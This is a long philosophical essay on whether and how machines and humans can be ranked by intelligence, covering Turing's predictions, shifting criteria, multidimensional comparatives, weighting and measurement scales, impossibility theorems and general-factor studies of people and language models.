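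In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we know how language models work because engineers built them to predict the next piece of text, and that this mechanism explains their behaviour without any mention of intelligence. To establish general intelligence, he says, we would need behaviour that the known mechanism couldn't fully account for. I don't think this can be right. Every machine has a mechanism, and if a full account of one ruled out intelligence, a complete neuroscience would rule out ours. Bergen also disputes how much we know. He says that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged, and that knowing the training goal is not the same as knowing how a model solves a particular problem.

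Kenny Easwaran questions whether people have *general* intelligence and doubts that Turing would have assumed they do, but Martin Peterson found the article fairly convincing.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a post on a philosophy blog, gives the reply that best fits a many-criteria account. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the article's question may be yes in one sense and no in another. This could mean that "human-level intelligence" is ambiguous, in which case each side can say which sense it means and the argument should end. It could also mean that the phrase has a single vague sense. Then the two sides can't end the argument that way, and the right verdict is that the case is unsettled.

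### Changing the criteria afterwards

In 1950 Alan Turing listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including learning from experience, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. When a machine does something on a list like this, people often decide that the task never required intelligence. They are sometimes right to change their minds, although supporters of AI complain about it.

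People who play chess well tend to be good at concentrating and planning, and it was reasonable to expect the same of a machine. But the program that beat Kasparov in 1997 played superbly without being able to plan anything outside chess. Chess was therefore a poor criterion of intelligence in machines, and dropping it corrected a mistake, though skill at chess can still be decent evidence of a child's intelligence.

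Special pleading means exempting a case from a standard, or holding it to a stricter one, without a good reason. One way to detect it is to apply the new criterion to people. According to Johnson, Eddy Chen and his co-authors complain that industry leaders demand perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries. Almost nobody has made a revolutionary discovery, so requiring one for intelligence would exclude nearly everyone. A bank may well insist on near-perfect reliability from software that moves money, but as a requirement for the job rather than for intelligence.

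It also helps to ask what was wrong with the old criterion. A sceptic can reasonably object that the program won by a method that works only for chess, but not merely that a computer can do it. A sceptic who proposes a replacement should be willing to say in advance what result would meet it, and then stick to that.

Supporters can cheat too, by dropping the criteria a model fails. Suppose a model meets seven criteria out of ten and fails on embodiment, autonomy and learning. If its supporters then decide that those three never mattered, its score rises from 70 to 100 per cent even though the model hasn't improved. Eddy Chen and his co-authors give a reason for each criterion they drop, so their argument deserves an answer. Story objects that one of those reasons doesn't fit their own definition.

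Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers would imitate people so well in typed conversation that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them after five minutes. He considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion, but he expected that by the end of the century, the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

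Successful imitation took more than twenty years longer than Turing expected. Millière and Buckner cite a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 passed as human at least 30 per cent of the time, and Johnson reports that in a 2025 test people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The change in language he predicted is incomplete, since philosophers still dispute that chatbots think.

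If the use of "intelligent" does change, it could change without anyone discovering anything. "Computer" used to mean a person who did calculations, and people extended it to machines without concluding that the machines were people. On the supervaluation view, a change in established use can change which weightings are admissible. Suppose that people who grow up with chatbots come to care much less about learning and adapting when they call something intelligent, so that only the weighting that favours reasoning still fits their use of the word. "The office program is intelligent" would then be true when they said it, even if nobody had changed the program's code.

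## Ranking two systems on many criteria

A company choosing between two office programs may care only which is more intelligent, not whether either is intelligent. Suppose a machine scores 9 out of 10 for reasoning and 1 for learning, a human scores 4 for each, and nothing else counts towards intelligence. These scores alone don't determine which is more intelligent, and the accounts described so far would need additions to settle the question.

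### More intelligent or more clearly intelligent

On one view, the more intelligent of two things is the clearer case of intelligence. Hans Kamp built a theory of comparatives on roughly this idea in 1975. D'Ambrosio and Hedden explain in *Multidimensional Adjectives* that Kamp considered every acceptable way of making a vague word exact. On his theory, Ann is at least as intelligent as Bob if she counts as intelligent under every acceptable exact meaning of the word under which Bob does.

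The theory fails when both people are clear cases, like the gifted physicist and her neighbour. Every acceptable meaning of "intelligent" covers both, so the theory implies that neither is more intelligent. Kamp fixed this by including meanings that are too strict for ordinary use, such as one that covers the physicist but not her neighbour. Ewan Klein fixed it by asking who would count as intelligent within a smaller group, for example among physicists. Either change gives the right answer, but the theory then no longer measures how clear a case someone is, because the neighbour is still a clear case.

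### An average person or an ideal one

Prototype accounts have a similar problem if the prototype is an average human. Suppose the average human has the profile (4, 4). Nothing can resemble that profile more closely than the average human does, so nothing could count as more intelligent than the average human. A genius with the profile (9, 9) would even rank below the machine, because the genius is 7.1 points from the average and the machine is only 5.8 points from it.

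The comparison makes sense if the prototype is an ideal. In 1985 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou found that when people rated examples of ordinary categories, resemblance to the other members mattered most. It didn't matter at all for categories that serve a goal, such as clothes to wear in the snow, where people judged each item by how close it came to an ideal. The ideal food for a diet, for example, has no calories, although few foods do. Later studies found that ideals influence ratings in ordinary categories too.

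Neisser's imagined person was an ideal, so his account can rank a machine above the average human, but whether it does depends on how we measure resemblance. With an ideal of (10, 10), the straight-line distance is 1.4 points for the genius, 8.5 for the human and 9.1 for the machine, so the human ranks above the machine. If we add up the shortfalls instead, the machine falls short by 10 points and the human by 12, so the machine ranks higher.

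Comparing machines with an ideal person also puts a ceiling on their scores. Measuring distance from the ideal penalises a machine for exceeding it. Counting only shortfalls avoids this, but then two machines that exceed the ideal on every ability tie, even if one is far better. To rank such machines, we have to drop the ideal and treat more of each ability as better.

### What the other accounts need

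A family resemblance account needs even more additions to rank two systems. A crow and a mathematician may resemble each other in several ways, but a list of resemblances doesn't establish which is more intelligent. Someone has to decide what counts as having more of each feature and how to combine the features.

A cluster account seems better suited to ranking, because applying it already involves counting criteria. D'Ambrosio and Hedden report that the linguist Galit Sassoon proposed this kind of rule for "intelligent". On her account, a person is intelligent if they reach the threshold on enough dimensions, meaning separate respects in which someone can be intelligent. She tentatively suggested that one person is at least as intelligent as another if the first reaches the threshold on at least as many dimensions as the second.

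In our example, the result depends on the thresholds. If the threshold is 3 for each ability, the human passes on both and the machine only on reasoning, so the human ranks higher. If the threshold is 5, the machine still passes on reasoning but the human passes on neither, so the machine ranks higher. D'Ambrosio and Hedden's stronger objection is that, with a threshold of 3, the human and the genius tie at two passes each, although the genius is far better at both abilities. Pass marks discard such differences, so to compare systems, a cluster account has to record how well each one meets each criterion.

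### Dominance

One profile dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The genius's (9, 9) dominates the human's (4, 4), so the genius is more intelligent no matter how important reasoning is relative to learning. Dominance also doesn't depend on how the examiners marked the tests, as long as better performance always gets a higher score.

Dominance assumes that more of each ability is always better, but some qualities may have an ideal amount. For instance, a system that never doubts its answers is overconfident, and one that doubts everything is useless. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, suggest redefining such a criterion as closeness to the ideal amount, so that a higher score is always better.

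The serious drawback of dominance is that it leaves many pairs unranked. The machine reasons better than the human but learns less well, so neither dominates. If scores on different abilities were unrelated and never tied, the chance that one of two systems dominates the other would be 1 in 2 with two abilities, but only 1 in 512 with ten. In people, high scores on one ability often go with high scores on another, which would make dominance more common. Adding criteria can't rank an unranked pair, because each system keeps the advantage it already had.

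Some of the unranked pairs seem easy to rank. Suppose one person scores 9 for reasoning and 3.9 for learning, and another scores 1 and 4 respectively. Neither dominates, but most people would call the better reasoner more intelligent. For this kind of reason, D'Ambrosio and Hedden find it implausible that dominance is the only way for one thing to surpass another overall.

A tempting shortcut is to count the abilities on which each system wins. The machine and the human then tie at one each. With three or more systems, the results can go round in a circle:

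| System | Reasoning | Learning | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Ranking one system above another when it wins on most criteria can produce a cycle. For example, A might beat B on reasoning and planning, B might beat C on reasoning and learning, and C might beat A on learning and planning. Majority voting can produce the same kind of cycle, but fairness to voters is a reason to count their votes equally. D'Ambrosio and Hedden point out that we don't owe fairness to dimensions, and that some abilities may matter more than others.

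### Weighted sums and products

Weights let us rank any pair. If reasoning has a weight of *w* and learning has the rest, 1 − *w*, the machine's weighted sum is

9*w* + 1(1 − *w*) = 1 + 8*w*

and the human's is 4 whatever the weights, because both of the human's scores are 4. The machine wins if 1 + 8*w* is greater than 4, which means that *w* has to be greater than 0.375. With equal weights, the weighted sum is the ordinary average, and the machine wins by 5 to 4.

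We could multiply the scores instead of adding them. The geometric mean is √(9 × 1) = 3 for the machine and √(4 × 4) = 4 for the human, so the human wins even though the weights are still equal. If we weight the scores by raising each to the power of its weight before multiplying, the machine wins only when reasoning has a weight above about 0.63. For any weight between 0.375 and 0.63, the machine wins if we add and the human wins if we multiply.

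The choice between adding and multiplying scores depends on how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. When we add with equal weights, an extra point for reasoning always makes up for a lost point for learning. When we multiply, percentage changes matter, so raising the machine's learning from 1 to 2 would help as much as doubling its reasoning. Multiplying suits a job that needs both abilities at once, like research, where good reasoning is of little use to someone who can't retain recent findings. An employer who can use the machine for reasoning and leave the learning to someone else should add the scores.

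Whichever rule we choose, we should use the same weights for both systems. D'Ambrosio and Hedden note that agility might matter less to a horse's athleticism than to a basketball player's. If we similarly gave reasoning a weight of 0.6 for machines and 0.3 for people, a machine with the profile (9, 1) would get 5.8 and a person with the same profile would get 3.4. Hedden and Nebel think that when weights seem to vary like this, we probably haven't found all the underlying dimensions. So anyone who feels sure that a person is more intelligent than a machine with identical scores should say which criterion is missing, and then score both on it.

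### When all the weightings agree

We can also check whether all admissible weightings give the same answer, as we did for the office program. D'Ambrosio and Hedden call a comparison determinately true if it holds under every admissible way of combining the dimensions.

Suppose the admissible weights for reasoning run from 0.4 to 0.6. The machine's weighted sum then lies between 4.2 and 5.8, always above the human's 4, so the machine is determinately more intelligent. If weights as low as 0.3 are also admissible, the machine's sum can fall to 3.4 and the comparison is unsettled. We only have to check the two ends of the range, because the sum rises steadily with the weight. If every weight from 0 to 1 were admissible, one system would be determinately more intelligent only if it dominated the other.

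The ranking can depend on the rule for combining scores as well as on the weights. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, the human has the higher score under every weighted product. The comparison is therefore unsettled for anyone who accepts both adding and multiplying, even though adding alone would settle it.

"More intelligent than" can also have borderline cases. A row of machines might all score 1 for learning, with reasoning scores that rise in tiny steps from 4 to 10. If we use weighted sums with weights from 0.4 to 0.6, machines that score below 6 for reasoning rank below the human on every weighting, and machines above 8.5 rank above the human on every weighting. The ranking of those in between depends on the weights. D'Ambrosio and Hedden describe a similar row of people with slowly improving hearts and lungs, and argue that no clear point separates those who are healthier than a given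 person from those who are not.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden use the example against Kamp's theory. When different exact meanings of "healthy" favour different people, his theory makes it false that either person is at least as healthy as the other. They prefer to say that one person is at least as healthy as the other but that it can be indeterminate which, though their framework allows either answer.

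### Scores without a common unit

All these calculations assume that a point for reasoning is comparable with a point for learning. If the examiners marked the reasoning test out of 5 instead of 10, the machine's 9 would become 4.5 and the human's 4 would become 2. They could also add five very easy questions to the learning test, which everyone would get right. Neither change would make the machine or the human more or less able.

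| Marking | Machine | Human | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9, 1 | 4, 4 | Machine, 5 to 4 | Human, 4 to 3 |
| Reasoning out of 5 | 4.5, 1 | 2, 4 | Human, 3 to 2.75 | Human, 2.8 to 2.1 |
| Five extra points for learning | 9, 6 | 4, 9 | Machine, 7.5 to 6.5 | Machine, 7.3 to 6 |

Changing the unit of the reasoning test reverses which system has the higher average, and moving the zero point of the learning test reverses which has the higher geometric mean. Each change leaves the other ranking the same.

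An ordinal scale, like gold, silver and bronze medals, records only order. On an interval scale, differences are meaningful too, but the zero is arbitrary. For example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, like length or weight, has a real zero, so one thing can be twice as long as another.

Averaging uses only the differences between scores, which must be comparable across abilities. Multiplying doesn't need a common unit, but every scale must have a real zero. D'Ambrosio and Hedden cite a theorem by Kai-Yuen Tsui and John Weymark about ratio scales with no negative values and no common unit. On such scales, a rule must be a weighted product if it ranks every pair consistently, puts one system above another that scores lower on every dimension, and doesn't change abruptly when scores change slightly.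 This is a good reason to multiply lengths, which have a real zero, but a test score of 0 usually means that the easiest question was too hard for someone, and rarely that they have none of the ability.

If the scores are only ordinal, neither method is reliable, because we could change the machine's 9 to a 5 without changing either system's rank. The machine would then lose on the average too, 3 to 4.

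We can create a common unit by measuring each score against the spread of scores in some group of people. Suppose the group averages 4 on both tests, and its scores typically vary by 2 points for reasoning and 1 for learning. The machine is then 2.5 units above average for reasoning and 3 below for learning, a total of −0.5, so it loses to the average person, whose total is 0. In another group with the same averages, the scores might vary by 1 point for reasoning and 2 for learning. The machine would be 5 units above average for reasoning and 1.5 below for learning, and would win with a total of 3.5. The ranking therefore depends on which group we choose as well as on the machine's scores.

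Linguists face a related puzzle about sentences that compare two different qualities. It makes sense to say that a plank is longer than a chasm is wide because length and width share a unit. In *Measurement, and interadjective comparisons*, Van Rooij argues that linguists can analyse comparisons between different adjectives using methods that economists developed to compare different people's well-being. Hedden and Nebel are more doubtful about comparing dimensions. They argue that well-being is at least the same kind of thing in everyone, but that it seems nonsensical to compare how courageous someone is with how honest they are. Reasoning and learning may be closer to each other than courage and honesty are, but nobody has found a natural unit for both.

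### Impossibility theorems

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1950s, in the form of combining many people's preferences into one ranking. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden adapt his theorem to adjectives by treating each dimension like a voter. Applied to intelligence, the conditions are:

- The rule uses only the order of the systems on each ability.
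- It ranks every pair, and if A is at least as intelligent as B and B as C, then A is at least as intelligent as C.
- It works for any possible combination of scores.
- A system that is better on every ability ranks higher overall.
- The ranking of two systems depends only on their own scores.
- No single ability always decides the result.

With at least three systems and a limited number of abilities, no rule meets all six conditions. A simple leaderboard, for example, breaks one of them because its ranking of two systems can depend on who else takes part, even when the two systems' own abilities stay the same. Suppose a system gets a point for each rival it beats on each ability. The machine and the human tie at one point each. If a chess program with the profile (6, 0) joins, the machine leads the human by 3 to 2. If a robot with the profile (3, 2) joins instead, the human leads by 3 to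 2.

If all six conditions governed "intelligent", nobody could be more intelligent than anyone else overall, only in some respect. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find this implausible because we use such words successfully, so they look for a condition to reject. They consider excluding unrealistic combinations, such as superb verbal intelligence with terrible spatial reasoning, but weaker versions of the condition allowing all combinations lead to similar theorems. Excluding lopsided profiles is also a poor option when comparing people with machines, because we may need to judge profiles like (9, 1).

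They think the most attractive ways to avoid having no acceptable rule are to use more information than how the systems rank on each ability, or to stop requiring a complete, consistent ranking. If we can compare a difference in one ability with a difference in another, weighted sums meet the other conditions. But infinitely many sets of weights work, which leaves too many acceptable rules.

Hedden and Nebel discuss a harder version of the problem, in which examiners can only rank systems for reasoning but have an interval scale for learning. The mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya studied groups of dimensions that have their own scales and can't be compared with each other. Under conditions like Arrow's, plus a ban on sudden jumps, one group must determine the overall ranking, and the others can't even break ties. Without the ban on sudden jumps, reasoning could come first, with learning as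 a tie-breaker. But then a system that scored 4.01 for reasoning and 0 for learning would rank above one that scored 4 and 10, which is absurd.

Hedden and Nebel's solution is to pay attention to units. Khmelnitskaya's theorem requires the ranking to stay the same whenever someone rescales the numbers in a permitted way, but the same change in the numbers can have two causes. If the reasoning scores drop from 9 and 4 to 4.5 and 2, the examiners may have changed the marking scale, or the machine and the human may both have become worse at reasoning. A change of scale shouldn't affect which is more intelligent, but a real loss of ability might.

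This means attaching each weight to a particular test and unit. If one point on the ten-point reasoning test is worth one point for learning, then half a point on the five-point version is worth the same. The machine then keeps its lead when the examiners mark the test out of 5. Hedden and Nebel don't claim to know which rule is right for any particular concept, and they accept that this may be indeterminate. Their solution makes a ranking possible, but someone still has to justify the original weights given to reasoning and learning.

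### Whether every pair has an answer

Perhaps the machine and the human can't be ranked because there is no fact about which is more intelligent. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), in *The case for comparability*, argue against this possibility for all comparatives. They claim that if two things can be more or less intelligent at all, one is more intelligent than the other or they are equally intelligent.

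Dorr and colleagues draw their main evidence from ordinary reasoning. If someone says that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, we conclude that Kyle's is better. In the same way, "the machine isn't as intelligent as the human" seems to imply that the human is more intelligent. If the two were incomparable, this inference would be invalid, because the machine wouldn't be as intelligent as the human but the human wouldn't be more intelligent either. Yet the inference sounds fine. They say that it sounds fine even with invented adjectives, which suggests that it depends on the logic of "more" and "as" rather than on the meaning of a particular word.

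Their opponents point to trade-offs. Kamp imagined that Jones is quicker-witted but Smith is much better at mathematical problems. We treat both qualities as signs of cleverness and have no established way of weighing them, so Kamp thought that neither "Smith is cleverer" nor "Jones is cleverer" is true. Another objection uses small improvements. Suppose neither the machine nor the human is more intelligent. If they were exactly equal, raising the machine's reasoning from 9 to 9.1 would make it more intelligent than the human. But such a small change doesn't seem enough to do that, so the machine can't have been more intelligent than the human, less intelligent or equally intelligent.

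The puzzle about small improvements doesn't force us to say that the machine and the human are incomparable, because the comparison may instead be indeterminate. On weighted sums, the original machine beats the human when reasoning has a weight above 0.375, and the improved machine does so when the weight is above about 0.370. If the admissible weights run from 0.3 to 0.6, both comparisons are unsettled, and the improvement only slightly widens the range of weights that favour the machine. But each individual weighting still either ranks one above the other or makes them equal.

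Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, defend the possibility that some things are incomparable in value. They reply to another of the arguments against it, which assumes that anything good is better than anything that isn't. The corresponding principle for intelligence is that anything intelligent is more intelligent than anything that isn't. A person who ranks systems only by dominance may have to reject this principle. If the machine counted as intelligent for its superb reasoning and the human narrowly fell short, the machine still wouldn't dominate the human. This is a serious drawback, because it is very odd to say that the machine is intelligent and the human isn't, but that the machine is not more intelligent.

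Even if Dorr and colleagues are right, their principle has modest practical consequences. It guarantees that the comparison has an answer, but not that the answer is determinate or that anyone can find it. It also applies only when the word means the same thing in both cases. A seminar and Fifth Avenue can both be long, but neither is longer than the other, because "long" refers to time for the seminar and distance for the avenue. Someone who thinks "intelligent" means different things for people and machines could accept the principle and still refuse to compare their intelligence.

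### Reporting a comparison

Anyone who reports that a machine is more intelligent than humans should first say which abilities they compared, how they tested each one, and what the scores mean. They should include abilities on which the machine did badly, and give every score as well as any total, so that readers can check for dominance and try other weights.

They should also say which humans they mean. Suppose half of a group has the profile (7, 1) and the other half has (1, 7). The average is (4, 4), although nobody has that profile. With a weight of 0.4 for reasoning, the machine scores 4.2 and beats the average human, who scores 4. But it beats only the half with the profile (7, 1), who score 3.4, and loses to the other half, who score 4.6. If they mean every human, one person with the profile (9, 2) would be enough to refute the claim that the machine is ahead, because that person would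 dominate it.

The report should give the weights, the reasons for them, and the rule for combining the scores, because adding and multiplying can produce different rankings. It should also show how far the weights can change before the ranking does. One number is enough for two abilities, but with more, the author can look for the smallest change in the weights that would reverse the ranking and say whether a reasonable person might make that change.

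For our example, a careful report might read: "We tested reasoning and learning, each out of 10. The machine scored 9 and 1, and the average adult in our sample scored 4 and 4. With the tests weighted equally, the machine leads by 5 to 4 on the average. It leads as long as reasoning has more than 37.5 per cent of the weight. On the geometric mean, which penalises its poor learning more heavily, it trails by 3 to 4." A headline would probably shorten this to "Machine more intelligent than humans", but a reader who cares more about learning could work out from the report why they disagree with the headline.

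## Whether intelligence can be put on one scale

Anyone who compares two systems on two tests can publish the weight given to each test and let readers try other weights. A general scale of intelligence would be far more ambitious, because it would have to rank people, crows and language models on everything an intelligent system might do. People who make predictions about AI often assume that such a scale exists, and describe machines as rising from below the human level to far above it.

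In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject what they call the linear model, the assumption that intelligence can be put on one scale. They build on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who pointed out that AI systems can far exceed people at some tasks and fall well short at others.

### The argument from many goals

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

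1. A system can be good at reaching one kind of goal in one kind of environment and bad at another, so a full description needs a separate entry for each combination.
2. There are a great many combinations, and no correct way to divide them up and count them.
3. There is no correct way to weigh them against each other either.
4. Any single number therefore depends on someone's choices. Another person could make different choices that are about as reasonable and get a very different number.

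The way tasks are counted can change how two systems compare. Suppose a delivery robot can cross a city and a chatbot can translate between 100 languages. If crossing a city and translating count as one task each, the two systems tie. If each combination of source and target language counts as a separate task, the chatbot leads by 9,900 to 1.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to the obvious way of weighting tasks, which is to favour those that people care about, because it makes our own species the standard without a good reason. People can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea. An employer can still reasonably favour human tasks, but the resulting scale measures usefulness to that employer.

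Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, suggest that evaluators measure generality instead of intelligence. They define generality as a model's expected performance across a range of tasks, and illustrate it with robots that play handball, badminton and polo. But calculating an expected score requires weighting each task by its probability. Suppose one robot scores 0.9 at handball and 0.2 at the other two games, while another scores 0.5 at all three. The second robot leads by 0.50 to 0.43 if the games are equally likely, but the first leads by 0.76 to 0.50 if handball comes up 80 per cent of the time. Measuring generality therefore still requires a choice of weights, even though it avoids the claim that one inner property explains performance.

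The argument from many goals shows that no single number is uniquely correct. Some rankings still aren't arbitrary, because every weighting gives the same order when one system dominates another. The fourth step also depends on how strongly the systems' abilities are correlated. If systems that do well at one task nearly always do well at the rest, different weightings will give similar rankings. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this, since they say a single scale loses a lot of information *to the extent* that the correlations between abilities are weak. They think the correlations are weak, and cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who held that people have several separate intelligences.

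### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose replacing the scale with a distinction between familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it resembles ours. It is outwardly familiar if it behaves as we do and inwardly familiar if it works by the same processes. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider AI the strangest intelligence we have encountered, because it has no body to feed and shares no evolutionary history with us.

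This is a kind of prototype account, with people as the prototype, but it measures strangeness rather than intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that a system very unlike us could still be highly intelligent, whereas Neisser treats distance from the ideal person as a lack of intelligence.

The distinction changes how we should interpret odd mistakes. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program will mislabel it. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see, so these failures don't prove that the programs understand nothing, as critics have claimed. Optical illusions cause people to make mistakes that would look just as odd to a creature with different eyes, and nobody concludes from them that people lack general intelligence.

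Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that neither one bizarre failure nor one excellent result, such as a high IQ score, shows whether a system has general ability. At best, IQ puzzles are a sign of wider abilities only in humans. Both conclusions concern only general ability, so a program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle may still be unfit to sort fruit, however well it does elsewhere. If IQ puzzles turned out to predict other abilities in machines too, a high score would be better evidence of general ability than Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow.

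### The comparison with strength

Scott Alexander (2023), in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, defends talk of intelligence by comparing it with talk of physical strength. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, which means he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, squeezing a grip meter and many other things. We use one word for all these abilities because they usually go together. If arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength, and neither helped anyone win a fight, the word would be useless.

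Alexander doesn't think everyone can be ranked by strength. Tyson might beat Arnold Schwarzenegger at boxing but lose to him at lifting, in which case neither is simply stronger. Similarly, Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

Alexander cites as evidence a correlation of 0.72 between the verbal and mathematics scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test. That is nearly as high as the correlation of 0.76 between the grip strengths of a person's two hands. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.72 means that for two test-takers picked at random, the one with the higher mathematics score also has the higher verbal score about three times in four.

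Correlations like this make the choice of weights less important. Two researchers might disagree completely about which of ten abilities count, so that one averages the first five and the other averages the remaining five. Their indices would share no abilities. The table shows how often the indices would still agree on which of two randomly chosen individuals ranks higher, again assuming bell-shaped scores.

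| Correlation between any two abilities | Correlation between the two indices | Pairs ranked the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.45 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 0.73 | 0.93 | 88% |

If the abilities are unrelated, the second index predicts the first no better than chance. If they correlate at 0.45, which is typical of people, the researchers agree on four pairs out of five even though they share no tests. They will disagree mainly about individuals who are close together or have very uneven profiles.

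### A common factor in people

Charles Spearman found in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, report that John Carroll later reanalysed more than 400 studies and found positive correlations in every one. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single score for each person that accounts for as much as possible of what the tests have in common. It typically accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance in people's test scores. When the same people take two varied sets of tests, the general factors from the two sets correlate highly.

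The pattern also appears outside rich Western countries. Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, collected 97 samples totalling 52,340 people. The first factor explained an average of 45.9 per cent of the variance.

These results count against Gardner's view if it means that human abilities are unrelated. But the general factor still isn't a good guide to any particular ability, since it leaves more than half of the variance unexplained. Alexander mentions that Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test, which is far above average but surprisingly low for the best chess player in the world.

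Psychologists also don't know what the general factor is. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains that most of their models treat it as a cause of test performance, but it could be a consequence, just as a country's average income results from what its residents earn. Deary and colleagues say that the statistical finding is solid but its cause is a mystery.

### A common factor in language models

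Researchers have looked for the same pattern in language models by treating each model as a test-taker. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used scores for 591 models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people.

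*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar analysis of 156 models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) has complete scores for only 19 models, but it also examines how the pattern changed over time. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors instead of one. The *ADELE technical blog* lists them as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

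| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general factor, 66% of variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | One general factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One main component, 90% |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors |

The percentages in the table aren't strictly comparable. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports 55 per cent by one standard method and 40 per cent by another for the same four tests. The number of tests also affects the percentage, because the main component of five uncorrelated tests would still account for at least 20 per cent of the variance.

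The choice of tests affects the results even more. Ilić and Gignac had no tests of spatial ability, and some of their knowledge tests were so alike that they correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. They suspect this inflated their general factor, and they point out that the verbal parts of a standard human IQ test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. Dhar and colleagues compared less similar tests and found that the models that scored best on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, were not always the ones whose answers people preferred on the voting site LMArena.

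Language models also differ from a human population in ways that raise the correlations. Krakauer points out that companies design each model to improve on earlier ones, so newer models tend to do better on every test. The models also learn from much the same text, and their developers know which tests to aim for. When he removed the effect of release date, the main component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, which is still large, so release date explains only part of the pattern.

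Krakauer argues that models are becoming more specialised. On four tests, the main component's share fell from 92 per cent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 80 per cent for the next six months and 64 per cent after that, but the last figure comes from only four models. He also removed the main component and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. This is weak evidence of specialisation. Once we subtract what five tests share, a model above its own average on some of them has to be below it on others, which by itself produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

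### Why the scores rise together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many kinds of tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one separately. Test scores would look much the same in both worlds.

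Epoch AI found a main component that accounted for about half of the variance, and a much smaller second one. Models that scored high on the second were good at working through tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of them were versions of Anthropic's Claude. Since Anthropic had concentrated on coding, Epoch AI took this as slight evidence for the contingent world. Claude is no longer weak at mathematics, as its part in the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows, but that fits both explanations too.

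The difference matters when someone uses an overall score to predict how a model will do on something new. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a single number and finds that it predicts scores on a wide range of existing tests well. In a deep world, but not a contingent one, we could expect that number to predict an unusual ability that no developer had worked on. Epoch AI suggests checking this with a test of something unusual, but admits that outsiders can't easily tell what is unusual for a model because they don't know what it saw in training.

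### From one population to another

Even a perfect correlation among people and another among machines would not put people and machines on the same scale. Take three people and three machines with these scores for reasoning and learning:

| | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 6, 6 |
| Machines | 7, 0 | 8, 0.5 | 9, 1 |

Within each group, reasoning and learning correlate perfectly, so every weighting gives the same order. But every machine reasons better and learns worse than every person, so the ranking between the groups depends entirely on the weights. Across all six, the correlation between reasoning and learning is −0.40. A psychologist who had studied only people could reasonably infer that strong reasoners learn well, but would be wrong about all three machines.

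In *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to place people and language models on one index. Most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options each. Many models do the reverse, so no single ranking can fit both results. The lab could include people in its one-number version only after dropping eight tests that people find easy, which are the tests that favour them.

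The Policy Lab therefore fitted four separate abilities and compared the models with nine levels of human performance, from an average person to a committee of experts. At the end of August 2026, the best models were ahead of every human level on science questions. They had roughly reached the level of a skilled generalist on long practical tasks, and had probably passed the average person but not the experts on abstract puzzles. People were ahead on a fourth group of older question-and-answer tests, but only because nobody had given them to recent models.

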